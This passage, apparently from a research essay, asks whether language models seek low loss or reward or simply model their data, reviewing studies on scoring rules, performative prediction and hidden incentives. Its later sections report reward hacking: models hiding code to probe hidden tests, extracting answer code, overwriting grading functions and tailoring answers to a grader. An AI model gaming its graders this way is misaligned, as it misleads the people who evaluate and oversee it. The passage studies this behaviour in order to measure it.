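Generated text also affects later training if developers collect it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that models will write or influence a growing share of training data, and says it is unclear what a model should output when predicting itself. In theory, the result of repeated retraining depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the response is weak enough and the loss is sufficiently smooth and bowl-shaped. The losses of neural networks generally aren't, so the theorem suggests what can happen but doesn't guarantee it.

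The formula from the bank example also fits a simple case of this kind. Suppose people use a certain word in half of the places where it would fit, and each new training set is 20 percent human text and 80 percent text from the latest model. If that model uses the word with probability *q*, the word's frequency in the new set is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8*q*, or 0.1 + 0.8*q*. A model that starts at 0.3 moves closer to the human frequency of 0.5 with each round of retraining.

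Without the human text, *q* stays the same on average from one model to the next, but random variation in the generated text can move it up or down, and nothing pulls it back. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 10,000 opportunities. If it doesn't appear, a new model that matches the word counts exactly will never use it again. As rare words disappear, the text becomes easier to predict and each model has a lower loss on its own training set, even if none of the models sought this.

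A tester could still check whether the changes have a consistent direction. In this simple process, a word's expected frequency in the next round equals its present frequency, so gains and losses should balance over many repetitions. A model that steered the text would push it toward easier continuations each time. The test is harder with real networks, because they probably learn common patterns better than rare ones and so drift toward common text even without steering.

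### A test for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a small test of whether a training method produces systems that change their own data. The learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number will be zero at the next step. Raising that prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance at the next step. This lowers the total loss whenever that variance is greater than 0.25, and a learner that does it fails the test.

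Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners could then fail at high rates, even though performance was measured the same way. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce its immediate error, so it misses the later benefit. Population-based training compares learners after the benefit has arrived and copies the ones that happened to use the trick.

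Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it. A second version of the test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent could accept a slightly lower reward now to help its future self. Some agents trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cooperated with their future selves even though training was supposed to count only immediate reward.

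They also tried a remedy that moves learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner never benefits from the changes it made. This worked in both small tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

In the prediction test, the learner's predictions are two numbers that training adjusts. The learner has no representation of a loss and cannot reason about the next step, but it can still fail the test. The test therefore detects what a training process selects for rather than what a finished system seeks. The test is still relevant to language models because developers who compare several versions on data gathered after deployment run an outer process of the same kind.

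The test is difficult to apply to a finished language model because the model has to learn the goal somehow. An experimenter could describe the game in a prompt, but a model that uses the trick might only be predicting how a clever player would act. Fine-tuning the model on the game for immediate reward would avoid the need for a description, but it would also change the model being tested. The published test may also be in the model's training data, so a capable model could recognize it. An unfamiliar game, perhaps described in an invented language, would make imitation less likely.

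### Telling a model that its forecast will be followed or ignored

A more direct test is to ask the model the same question twice with its parameters frozen. One prompt states that people will read the forecast and respond in a specified way. The other states that nobody will see it until the outcome is known.

Hubinger and his co-authors discuss the second situation as a way to make a predictor safer. They note that a model may treat it as unlikely that people would ignore a powerful predictor, and may infer that something else is wrong with the world. They propose that people commit in advance to letting a random number decide whether anyone looks at the prediction. In the paired test, a coin toss can decide this, and the prompt states the result.

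The bank example needs a small change for this purpose. As it stands, the loss-seeker has two equally good forecasts, and one of them lies in the same direction from 0.3 as the data-modeler's 0.5. If the chance of failure after publication is 0.08 + 0.8*q* instead, the tie disappears and the predictors move in opposite directions:

| Predictor | Forecast will be ignored | Forecast will be followed |
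|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind data-modeler | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Data-modeler that allows for its influence | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss-seeker | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A low forecast could also mean that the model is trying to save the bank. The experimenter can check this with a mirror-image case, in which a high forecast gives the lowest loss. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast, and with probability 0.12 + 0.8*q* if someone publishes a forecast of *q*. A data-modeler that allows for its influence now reports 0.60. A loss-seeker reports about 0.97, which raises the probability of failure to about 0.90. A model trying to protect depositors would not report such a high forecast, because doing so makes the failure more likely.

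The form of the forecast also matters, because if a model writes "3 percent" in a chat, its cross-entropy loss depends on how well it predicted those words, not on whether the bank fails. To test for the loss that pretraining uses, the program should show people the probability that the model gives to the next token of a news report, such as "failed" or "survived". The outcome then determines the actual token, and the published number is the prediction that gets scored.

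A model may keep its forecast the same for reasons other than ignoring its influence. It may be unable to do the calculation, or it may predict that it won't be scored and so have no loss to lower. To check that the model can predict how depositors respond, the experimenter can ask it separately for the chance that the bank fails after a given forecast. It is harder to check that the model treats an ignored forecast as having no effect. Hubinger and colleagues point out that other AI systems might predict what the model would have said and act on that, in which case its output would still be linked to the outcome. If the bank is invented, the experimenter can specify that no such systems exist.

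## Scoring rules that do not reward true probabilities

The proof's third condition is that the scoring rule is strictly proper. We can see what this condition does by changing only how a program scores predictions of the same text. Suppose a predictor estimates that the next entry in a lighthouse keeper's logbook will be "calm" with probability 0.6, "swell" with 0.3 or "storm" with 0.1.

The program could use the logarithmic loss or the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score takes the difference between each token's reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the token that came and 0 for every other, and adds up the squares of these differences. The program could also measure plain accuracy by drawing one token from the reported probabilities and checking whether it matches the logbook.

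| Report for "calm", "swell", "storm" | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.540 | 46% |
| One third each | 1.099 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.800 | 60% |

Lower is better for the log loss and the Brier score. Writing *p* for the beliefs and *q* for the report, the expected Brier score is

1 − Σ *p*(*y*)² + Σ [*q*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)]².

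Only the last sum depends on the report, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, like the log loss, so we can't tell a loss-seeker from a data-modeler by switching between the two.

Expected accuracy is Σ *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*), an average of the beliefs weighted by the report. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best report puts all its weight on "calm" and is right 60 percent of the time. A system that draws its answers from its own estimate is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 percent of the time. A loss-seeker that knows about the switch to accuracy should always say "calm", while a data-modeler should keep drawing "storm" one time in ten.

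The difference disappears if the program takes the token with the highest reported probability instead of drawing one. Reporting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then also scores 60 percent, because "calm" still has the highest probability. This form of accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, so a loss-seeker gains nothing by exaggerating. The test therefore has to score drawn tokens.

Networks trained under different strictly proper rules can end up with different predictions. The Brier score requires a probability for every possible outcome, which is unmanageable for whole sentences, but *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) notes that scoring one token at a time avoids this. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports training language generators from scratch with token-level versions of the log loss, the Brier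 score and the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. The generators trained with the Brier score learned slowest and had the worst final results, although all three rules have the same optimum. One explanation is that the log loss gives larger gradients early in training. A difference between two networks trained under different rules can therefore come from how they learned rather than from what either seeks.

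### Classifiers that copy wrong labels

A well-known set of experiments seems to show networks matching the frequencies of labels in their training data, even where always giving the most likely label would be more accurate. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained image classifiers on partly corrupted labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and in the first experiment labeled each photograph only as "animal" or "object". They changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 0.3, then trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

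On new photographs, the network labeled roughly 30 percent of the cats as objects but rarely did so with other animals, although none of its training labels identified cats. A classifier that maximized accuracy would have labeled every cat an animal, since that label was correct 70 percent of the time.

In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled photographs from one of the ten classes as another class, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The most accurate classifier would always use the original label when that probability was below 0.5 and always use the new one when it was above 0.5. The network instead gave new photographs from that class the new label at close to the rate in its training data. Predicted and true rates were also close in a test without corrupted labels. AlexNet, an older network, correctly labeled only 56.5 percent of photographs in a collection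 with 1,000 classes, and often confused one breed of dog with another. But it labeled 20.9 percent of the dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4 percent.

Hubinger and colleagues write that distributional generalization "seems like evidence" of a predictive model rather than one "just optimizing cross-entropy loss". Their list of open problems includes how far language models show the same pattern, both after pretraining and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

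This reading is partly right, because a network that confidently labels 30 percent of cats as objects is not minimizing its expected loss on new photographs. Suppose it gives probability 0.99 to whichever label it chooses. If the new labels have the same errors as the old ones, its choices match them for 58 percent of the cats, and its expected loss is about 1.94 nats. Giving 0.7 to "animal" and 0.3 to "object" for every cat would reduce the expected loss to 0.611 nats.

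But a data-modeler would also report 0.7 and 0.3 on every cat, and its top label would always be "animal". The network's labels have the right frequencies only across many cats, and its single answer for any one cat may be wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only these answers, not the probabilities behind them (the 0.99 above is an assumption), so their experiments don't show whether the network had a good probability estimate for each photograph.

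One could reply to Hubinger and his co-authors that a small classifier has no goals and simply fits the noise in its labels. The experiments strongly support this reply, since decision trees also copied the corruption, as did kernel methods, which classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the result, under mild assumptions, for the simplest method, which gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. This method does not estimate probabilities or minimize a loss. If the most similar training photograph is nearly always a cat when the new one is, and 30 percent of the training cats have the wrong label, about 30 percent of the new cats will get the wrong label too.

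The pattern also depends on how closely the classifier fits its labels. Networks whose training stopped early had not yet learned the wrong labels, and they reproduced less of the corruption on new photographs. In a vote among many networks, the correct label usually won, so the group behaved much more like a classifier that maximizes accuracy. The vote seems unlikely to have given the networks a new goal.

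So the experiments are weak evidence about what a network seeks. Finding frequency matching in a base model wouldn't help either, because both a loss-seeker and a data-modeler match frequencies under the log loss. Finding it would be more informative in a model trained with a reward that favors the most likely answer, if that training had gone on long enough to remove it.

### Reinforcement learning on the next token

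*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies such a reward to next-token prediction. The model writes out its reasoning about what comes next in a text, then commits to a single prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. The model produces eight responses to each context, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

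A system that maximized this reward would always output the most likely token. In the logbook, it would output "calm" and earn 0.60 on average, compared with 0.46 for sampling from its estimated probabilities. It would also stop after one token, since a longer prediction earns no extra reward and is less likely to match.

Training pushes toward the same behavior whatever the network seeks. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on a token's raw score is *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*) − *R*], where *R* is the average reward. If the network already predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then *R* is 0.46, and the pushes are +0.084 for "calm", −0.048 for "swell" and −0.036 for "storm". Under the log loss, all three pushes would average zero here. With the exact-match reward, training continues until "calm" has nearly all the probability.

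Dong and colleagues trained a model on solutions to competition mathematics problems, after removing tokens that a small model could easily predict. On the hardest tokens in their test set, the trained model was right 23.75 percent of the time. The original model was right 20.43 percent of the time when they took its most likely token without any reasoning. Because this baseline already used the most likely token, the improvement can't come only from choosing that token instead of sampling. The trained model's reasoning probably improved its estimates too.

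The experiment would be a poor test of motive, though it wasn't meant as one. The model was prompted to find the "most probable next token", so if it always names the likeliest token, it may only be following instructions. The experiment also started from a model already trained in reasoning. Dong and colleagues leave training from an ordinary base model to future work.

Dong and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct token and, for a wrong one, the probability the model gave it. A model that put all its probability on any one token would get the full reward whether or not the token was right, so a system that understood the rule and sought reward could stop predicting altogether. The researchers report that their alternative rewards generally performed about as well as the exact-match one, so the models apparently didn't learn to do this in their runs.

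*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward based on probabilities. The model again writes a thought before each prediction. The reward is the log probability it then gives the actual next token, minus the log probability a baseline gives that token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of "storm" from 0.10 to 0.20 and the next token is "storm", the reward is ln 2, about 0.69.

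Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, for a given thought, the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy compared with the baseline. After any thought, the system therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief. A loss-seeker and a data-modeler that had written the same thought would both report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under this reward, but would behave differently under the exact-match reward. The choice of reward therefore matters more than the use of reinforcement learning.

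Training selects the thoughts for their effect on a later prediction, which it doesn't do for outputs in ordinary pretraining. The thoughts still can't affect the text, because it already exists.

The baseline separates high reward from low loss in another way. It uses a slowly updated average of the network's parameters, so the reward rises if the network gets worse at predicting without a thought, even if its predictions after a thought are no better. A system that sought reward over a long run, unlike one that sought low loss, would therefore have a reason to predict badly whenever it had no thought to work with. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they made the baseline lag behind the current network partly to reduce reward hacking, but their concern was that a baseline with no lag would invite degenerate strategies.

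### Stated confidence under two rewards

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning scores answers to questions rather than next tokens, usually with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward takes no account of how confident the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with a reward that also depends on the confidence *q* that the model states. With *a* = 1 for a correct answer and *a* = 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

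*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

The second term is a Brier score for the model's confidence in its own answer.

They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and measured expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Questions | Base model | Correctness reward only | With the Brier term |
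|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, used in training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, used in training | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other sets, after training on mathematics | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The Brier term reduced accuracy only slightly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the term was right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.0 percent for the model trained without it.

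The errors of the model trained only for correctness are almost exactly what it would get by claiming certainty every time. It was right on 63.0 percent of the HotpotQA questions, so constant certainty would give an error of 1 − 0.63, or 0.37. On the six other sets it was right 53.9 percent of the time, and its error was 0.46. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the binary reward is the same for every stated confidence, so a reward-maximizer would have no reason to prefer one level over another, and training left the model's habit of overconfidence in place.

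Damani and colleagues show that the log loss can't replace the Brier term, even though both are strictly proper. If the model's best answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct, giving it with a confidence of 0.5 yields an average reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 with the log loss, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0 yields 0. A model that maximizes reward would therefore answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being correct. With the Brier term, an answer whose chance of being correct is *p* yields an average reward of *p*² if the model states *p* as its confidence, so the answer most likely to be correct is always best.

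The log loss and the Brier score reward the same report on fixed text because the system can't choose what it predicts. Here it can, because it chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts. The third condition holds for the stated confidence, but the second fails.

### Being trained on a rule and being told of one

In these experiments, training on a new reward changed the models' behavior by changing their parameters. That doesn't meet the counterfactual criterion, which requires a finished model to change its output when someone merely tells it about a new rule.

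Training can change a model's stated confidence much more than prompting does. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. However, the prompt asked for a more careful estimate without telling the model that its confidence would now count toward its score.

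Researchers have told question-answering models how their answers will be scored. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points, and abstaining earns 0. Only the penalty *λ* changes between system prompts. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties as high as 100, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure.

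These designs come close to the required test, but they can't distinguish a model that seeks a score from one that obeys a user. *Honesty over Accuracy* tells the model to maximize its expected reward, and one of the prompts in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) has a similar instruction. An assistant that abstains more as the penalty rises may only be following instructions, as its post-training taught it to do.

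Keeping the parameters frozen during the test doesn't fully solve this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a confidence threshold with each question and, for some methods, also uses the corresponding scoring rule as the training reward. A model trained this way can abstain more when its prompt gives a higher threshold, even with frozen parameters, because it learned to do so in training. The test therefore needs a scoring rule unlike any used to reward the model in training.

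A model could also fail to respond to the scoring rule because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) rules out this explanation with a prompt that includes both the scoring rule and the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The model must then either give the answer or abstain.

### A test with an announced rule

An experimenter can use the logbook to test a base model. They invent one with several hundred entries, drawn at random so that 60 percent are "calm", 30 percent "swell" and 10 percent "storm". In the prompt, they include all but the last entry and say that the keeper finished the book long ago. They then read the model's probabilities for the last entry without generating any text. They first check that these probabilities are close to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the prompt doesn't mention scoring.

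A header then lists four scoring rules and gives the number of the one that applies, which is chosen by rolling a die. Only that number differs between versions of the header, so no version mentions storms more than another. Because the choice is random, the model also has no reason to treat it as information about the logbook.

The table gives the probabilities that each predictor should report for "calm", "swell" and "storm". The last column is for a loss-seeker that thinks the header has only a 10 percent chance of being true, and expects the usual log loss if it is false.

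| Announced rule | Data-modeler | Loss-seeker that believes the header | Loss-seeker that mostly doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Accuracy of a drawn token | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.61, 0.29, 0.10 |
| Log loss, counted 100 times if "storm" comes | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.92 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 |

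The Brier rule is a control because it rewards true probabilities. Neither predictor should respond to it, so if the probabilities change, the header has either disrupted the model's predictions or acted as evidence about the text.

Accuracy is a poor choice of scoring rule for a model that may assign the header a low probability of being true. If one point of accuracy counts as much as one nat of loss, such a loss-seeker raises its reported probability of "calm" by only about 0.01, because a confident report would incur too much loss if the usual log loss applied. A large multiplier on a rare token works much better. If the model gives the header a 10 percent chance of being true, a factor of 100 gives "storm" an average weight of 10.9, and the best report for it is still 0.55. Even at a one percent chance, the best report would be 0.18. A larger factor might make the header less believable,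 so the experimenter should try several.

The last rule also makes it easier to distinguish the rule's effect from a general increase in confidence. A header about scoring might make a model more confident, perhaps because people in forecasting contests write confidently. This would raise the probability of "calm", while the rule should raise the probability of "storm". The experimenter can also repeat the test with "calm" or "swell" as the rare entry, in case the word itself has some effect.

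Imitation remains the main difficulty. A base model may treat the page as the record of a contest and predict a contestant's answer rather than the keeper's entry. A clever contestant would answer "storm" under the last rule, so a data-modeler would predict "storm" too. The experimenter can check for this with a second set of headers in which the rule applies only to another language model, which will read the same page tomorrow. If the probability of "storm" rises by the same amount in both sets, the header has probably changed which text the model treats as likely to come next on the page. A loss-seeker should respond only when the rule applies to its own prediction.

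This check assumes that a base model takes "the model now reading this page" to mean itself, which it may not. The experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate prompt, which report would score best under each rule. If it can't answer, an unchanged 0.10 for "storm" is no evidence that it models its data. If it answers correctly and still reports 0.10 under every rule, it could be a loss-seeker only if it didn't recognize itself in the header or was almost certain that the header was false.

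## Exploitable graders and access to the loss computation

Only some mistakes in a scoring procedure can separate a loss-seeker from a data-modeler. A wrong answer key in the training text can't, because the key is part of the text that both are predicting. If a quiz book gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, both predict "Sydney", just as both predicted "blind" in the sentence about bats.

A checker that accepts something no author would write does distinguish a predictor that seeks low loss from one that models its data. In the logbook example, the next entry is "calm" with probability 0.6, "swell" with probability 0.3, or "storm" with probability 0.1. A program samples one word from the model's probabilities and checks whether it matches the actual entry. Suppose the program has a bug and also accepts a row of hash signs, which no lighthouse keeper has ever written as a weather entry.

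| Predictor | Output | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Data-modeler | Draws from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 46% |
| Loss-seeker that doesn't know of the bug | Always "calm" | 60% |
| Loss-seeker that knows of the bug | Always hash signs | 100% |

A loss-seeker that suspects the bug should use the hash signs only if it puts the chance that the bug is real above 60 percent, since "calm" is right 60 percent of the time. If its best guess were right only 10 percent of the time, a chance above 10 percent that the bug is real would be enough. A tester should therefore use text that is hard to predict.

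The text's author must also have had no reason to write the accepted string. This is easy to arrange for an old logbook but harder for code, because programmers sometimes trick automatic checkers and describe online how they did it. A data-modeler would therefore give such tricks some probability too.

### Scoring the model's own output

Ordinary pretraining has no checker of this kind. In post-training by reinforcement learning, however, a grader scores whole responses the model writes, without a fixed text to compare them with. The grader may be a test suite or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. If the grader has a flaw, training also increases the frequency of responses that exploit it.

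The definition of a loss-seeker is easy to adapt for post-training, where it means a system that chooses the response it expects to score best. For a data-modeler, we first have to decide what text it is now estimating. Hubinger and colleagues suggest an answer, the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) conditioning hypothesis. It holds that the post-trained model still predicts text as it did after pretraining, but under a condition that training has built in, much as if every prompt began with a note that a helpful answer follows. The rival hypothesis is that training has turned the model into an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively. They consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

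They describe two ways in which training could produce the agent instead. First, a pretrained model needs machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. If post-training only ever requires one helpful character, gradient descent might discard most of the model of that character and keep the part that plans, which would then choose the outputs directly. Second, a post-trained model has to store its condition in its parameters, whereas a prompted model gets it from the prompt. A complicated condition might take more information to store than a simple goal together with the ability to work out what earns reward.

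In favor of the conditioning hypothesis, Hubinger and his co-authors cite a mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from its pretrained version. Write *b*(*y*) for the probability that the pretrained model gives to a response *y*, *r*(*y*) for the reward and *β* for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model then gives *y* a probability proportional to

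*b*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A strong penalty keeps the update small, and as the penalty approaches zero, the result approaches the pretrained model conditioned on high reward.

The formula implies that how often a trained model cheats depends on how common correct programs were, relative to tricks, before training. Suppose that on some programming task, 30 percent of a pretrained model's programs are correct, 0.1 percent trick the tests and the rest fail. Any program that passes earns a reward of 1. The update multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so correct programs remain 300 times as common as tricks, however strong the update. Now suppose that on a much harder task, only 0.01 percent of the programs are correct, while 0.1 percent still trick the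 tests. Tricks then make up 91 percent of the programs that pass. A model that only predicted passing programs would rarely cheat on the first task but would cheat most of the time on the second.

An agent pursuing reward would behave differently on the easier task. It would trick the tests there too if it was at all unsure that its honest program would pass and expected no penalty for cheating. Frequent cheating on hard tasks is therefore poor evidence against the conditioning hypothesis, and cheating on tasks the model could easily have solved is better evidence.

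Real post-training may not preserve these proportions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that models trained by reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, in which they settle on one successful kind of response and stop producing others that would have scored as well. This shouldn't happen in the limit that Korbak and Perez describe. A model could settle on a trick because it happened to find the trick early, without representing its reward at all.

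Even if the conditioning hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have built in. A reward for helpfulness might lead the model to predict a very helpful AI, or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the same scores.

### Models that cheat their graders

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward by violating the intent of a request. In 2024, Carson Denison and co-authors trained language models in a series of increasingly sophisticated environments, all of which could be exploited. Hu, Wright and colleagues write in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that this training increased cheating on the remaining tasks and could even lead a model to change its reward function directly.

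By 2026, cheating was common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

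Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and normally counts cheating as failure. This gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

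No data remain for those long tasks, which suggests that the model cheated in every attempt. A reward-seeking agent might well do so, but a conditioned predictor would also cheat most where honest solutions are rare, as in the harder programming task above. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the frequency of cheating depends partly on the test and can't be treated as a measure of the model's goals.

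A model can also cheat without representing its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". This is reward hacking, but it may be just a habit. They reserve "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards honest work might never hack anything.

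### Cheating learned from reading about it

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model would cheat more after reading that models like it cheat. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large collections of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Neither collection contained a demonstration of a hack. They continued training pretrained models on one collection or the other, then gave them requests that invited cheating, along with a few examples of good behavior.

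| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a series, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku base model, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku base model, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

A data-modeler would show this pattern. It was trained on many documents reporting that Claude cheats, so it gives cheating more probability when it predicts what Claude will write next. It would also predict that Claude's private notes mention reward, because the documents describe Claude as driven to maximize it. Even explicit reasoning about how to get a higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself seeks one.

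The last column shows that a model can reason about reward more while hacking less. The researchers think the reasoning increased because some of the "never hacks" documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward.

One model in the series did not hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Some criteria for hacking were also vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language, so an innocent answer could count as a hack. Hu and his co-authors call the work preliminary.

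They also tested for a more serious kind of cheating by giving Haiku models Python exercises along with the code that would grade them. A flaw in that code let a submission replace the grading function with one that always reported success. These models had first received a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on documents about hacking attempted the replacement in 0.09 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.03 percent. A model trained on neither collection attempted it in 0.02 percent of cases and never succeeded. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or close to it, though some weaker effects of the documents remained.

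In another experiment, the documents still influenced the models after the visible effects had mostly disappeared. After supervised training in helpfulness, the models showed very little reasoning about reward. Reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged hacking then made all of them hack more, but those trained earlier on documents stating that Claude hacks reasoned about reward much more often. Pretraining text may therefore affect which explanation of its own rewards a model later adopts.

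### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues also use synthetic documents, but to change what a model believes about its grader. They expect capable models to distrust announcements about grading in a prompt, which the earlier test with "hob" and its triple penalty relied on, so they use training to instill the belief instead. This training changes the parameters, but it consists of documents about the grader and doesn't reward the behavior that the researchers then measure.

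The researchers train two copies of a model. One copy trains on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions. If the first did so 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority helps to rule out that the model is only following the user's preferences, or that it writes comprehensions just because the documents mention them.

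They applied the method to checkpoints saved during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to increase from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gaps stayed small and changed less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it couldn't complete without it. Whether it kept the promise depended strongly on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or task completion.

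To check the method, they applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The gap on comprehensions was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less strongly changed far less.

This is better evidence of score-seeking than a count of cheating attempts, because the behavior changes with the model's beliefs about the score. But it doesn't exclude the conditioning hypothesis. A model that reinforcement learning has taught to predict "text that scores well" should also predict more comprehensions if it comes to believe that graders prefer them.

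The size of the change might distinguish an agent from a predictor. Suppose a pretrained model uses comprehensions and loops equally often, and the post-trained model assigns comprehensions a 90 percent chance of passing and loops 80 percent. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing should always write comprehensions. A predictor conditioned on a single pass should write them about 53 percent of the time (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)). But a predictor conditioned on 20 passes in a row would write them 91 percent of the time. Testers usually don't know how strong a condition training has built in, so the calculation is useful only for models whose update is known to be mild.

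An experimenter could also combine the two kinds of document. One set would report that graders reward comprehensions but AI systems write loops anyway, and another would report the reverse. A model that predicts what an AI system would write should follow the reported habit, while a model that seeks a high score should write what the graders reward. A predictor conditioned on high scores would also write what the graders reward, so this comparison can distinguish score-seeking from imitation of AI systems in general, but not from every form of prediction.

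Models sometimes reveal such reasoning unprompted. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a seemingly stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Awareness is weaker evidence than the answer of 4, because a model can represent what a grader rewards without acting on it.

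### Changing the loss record

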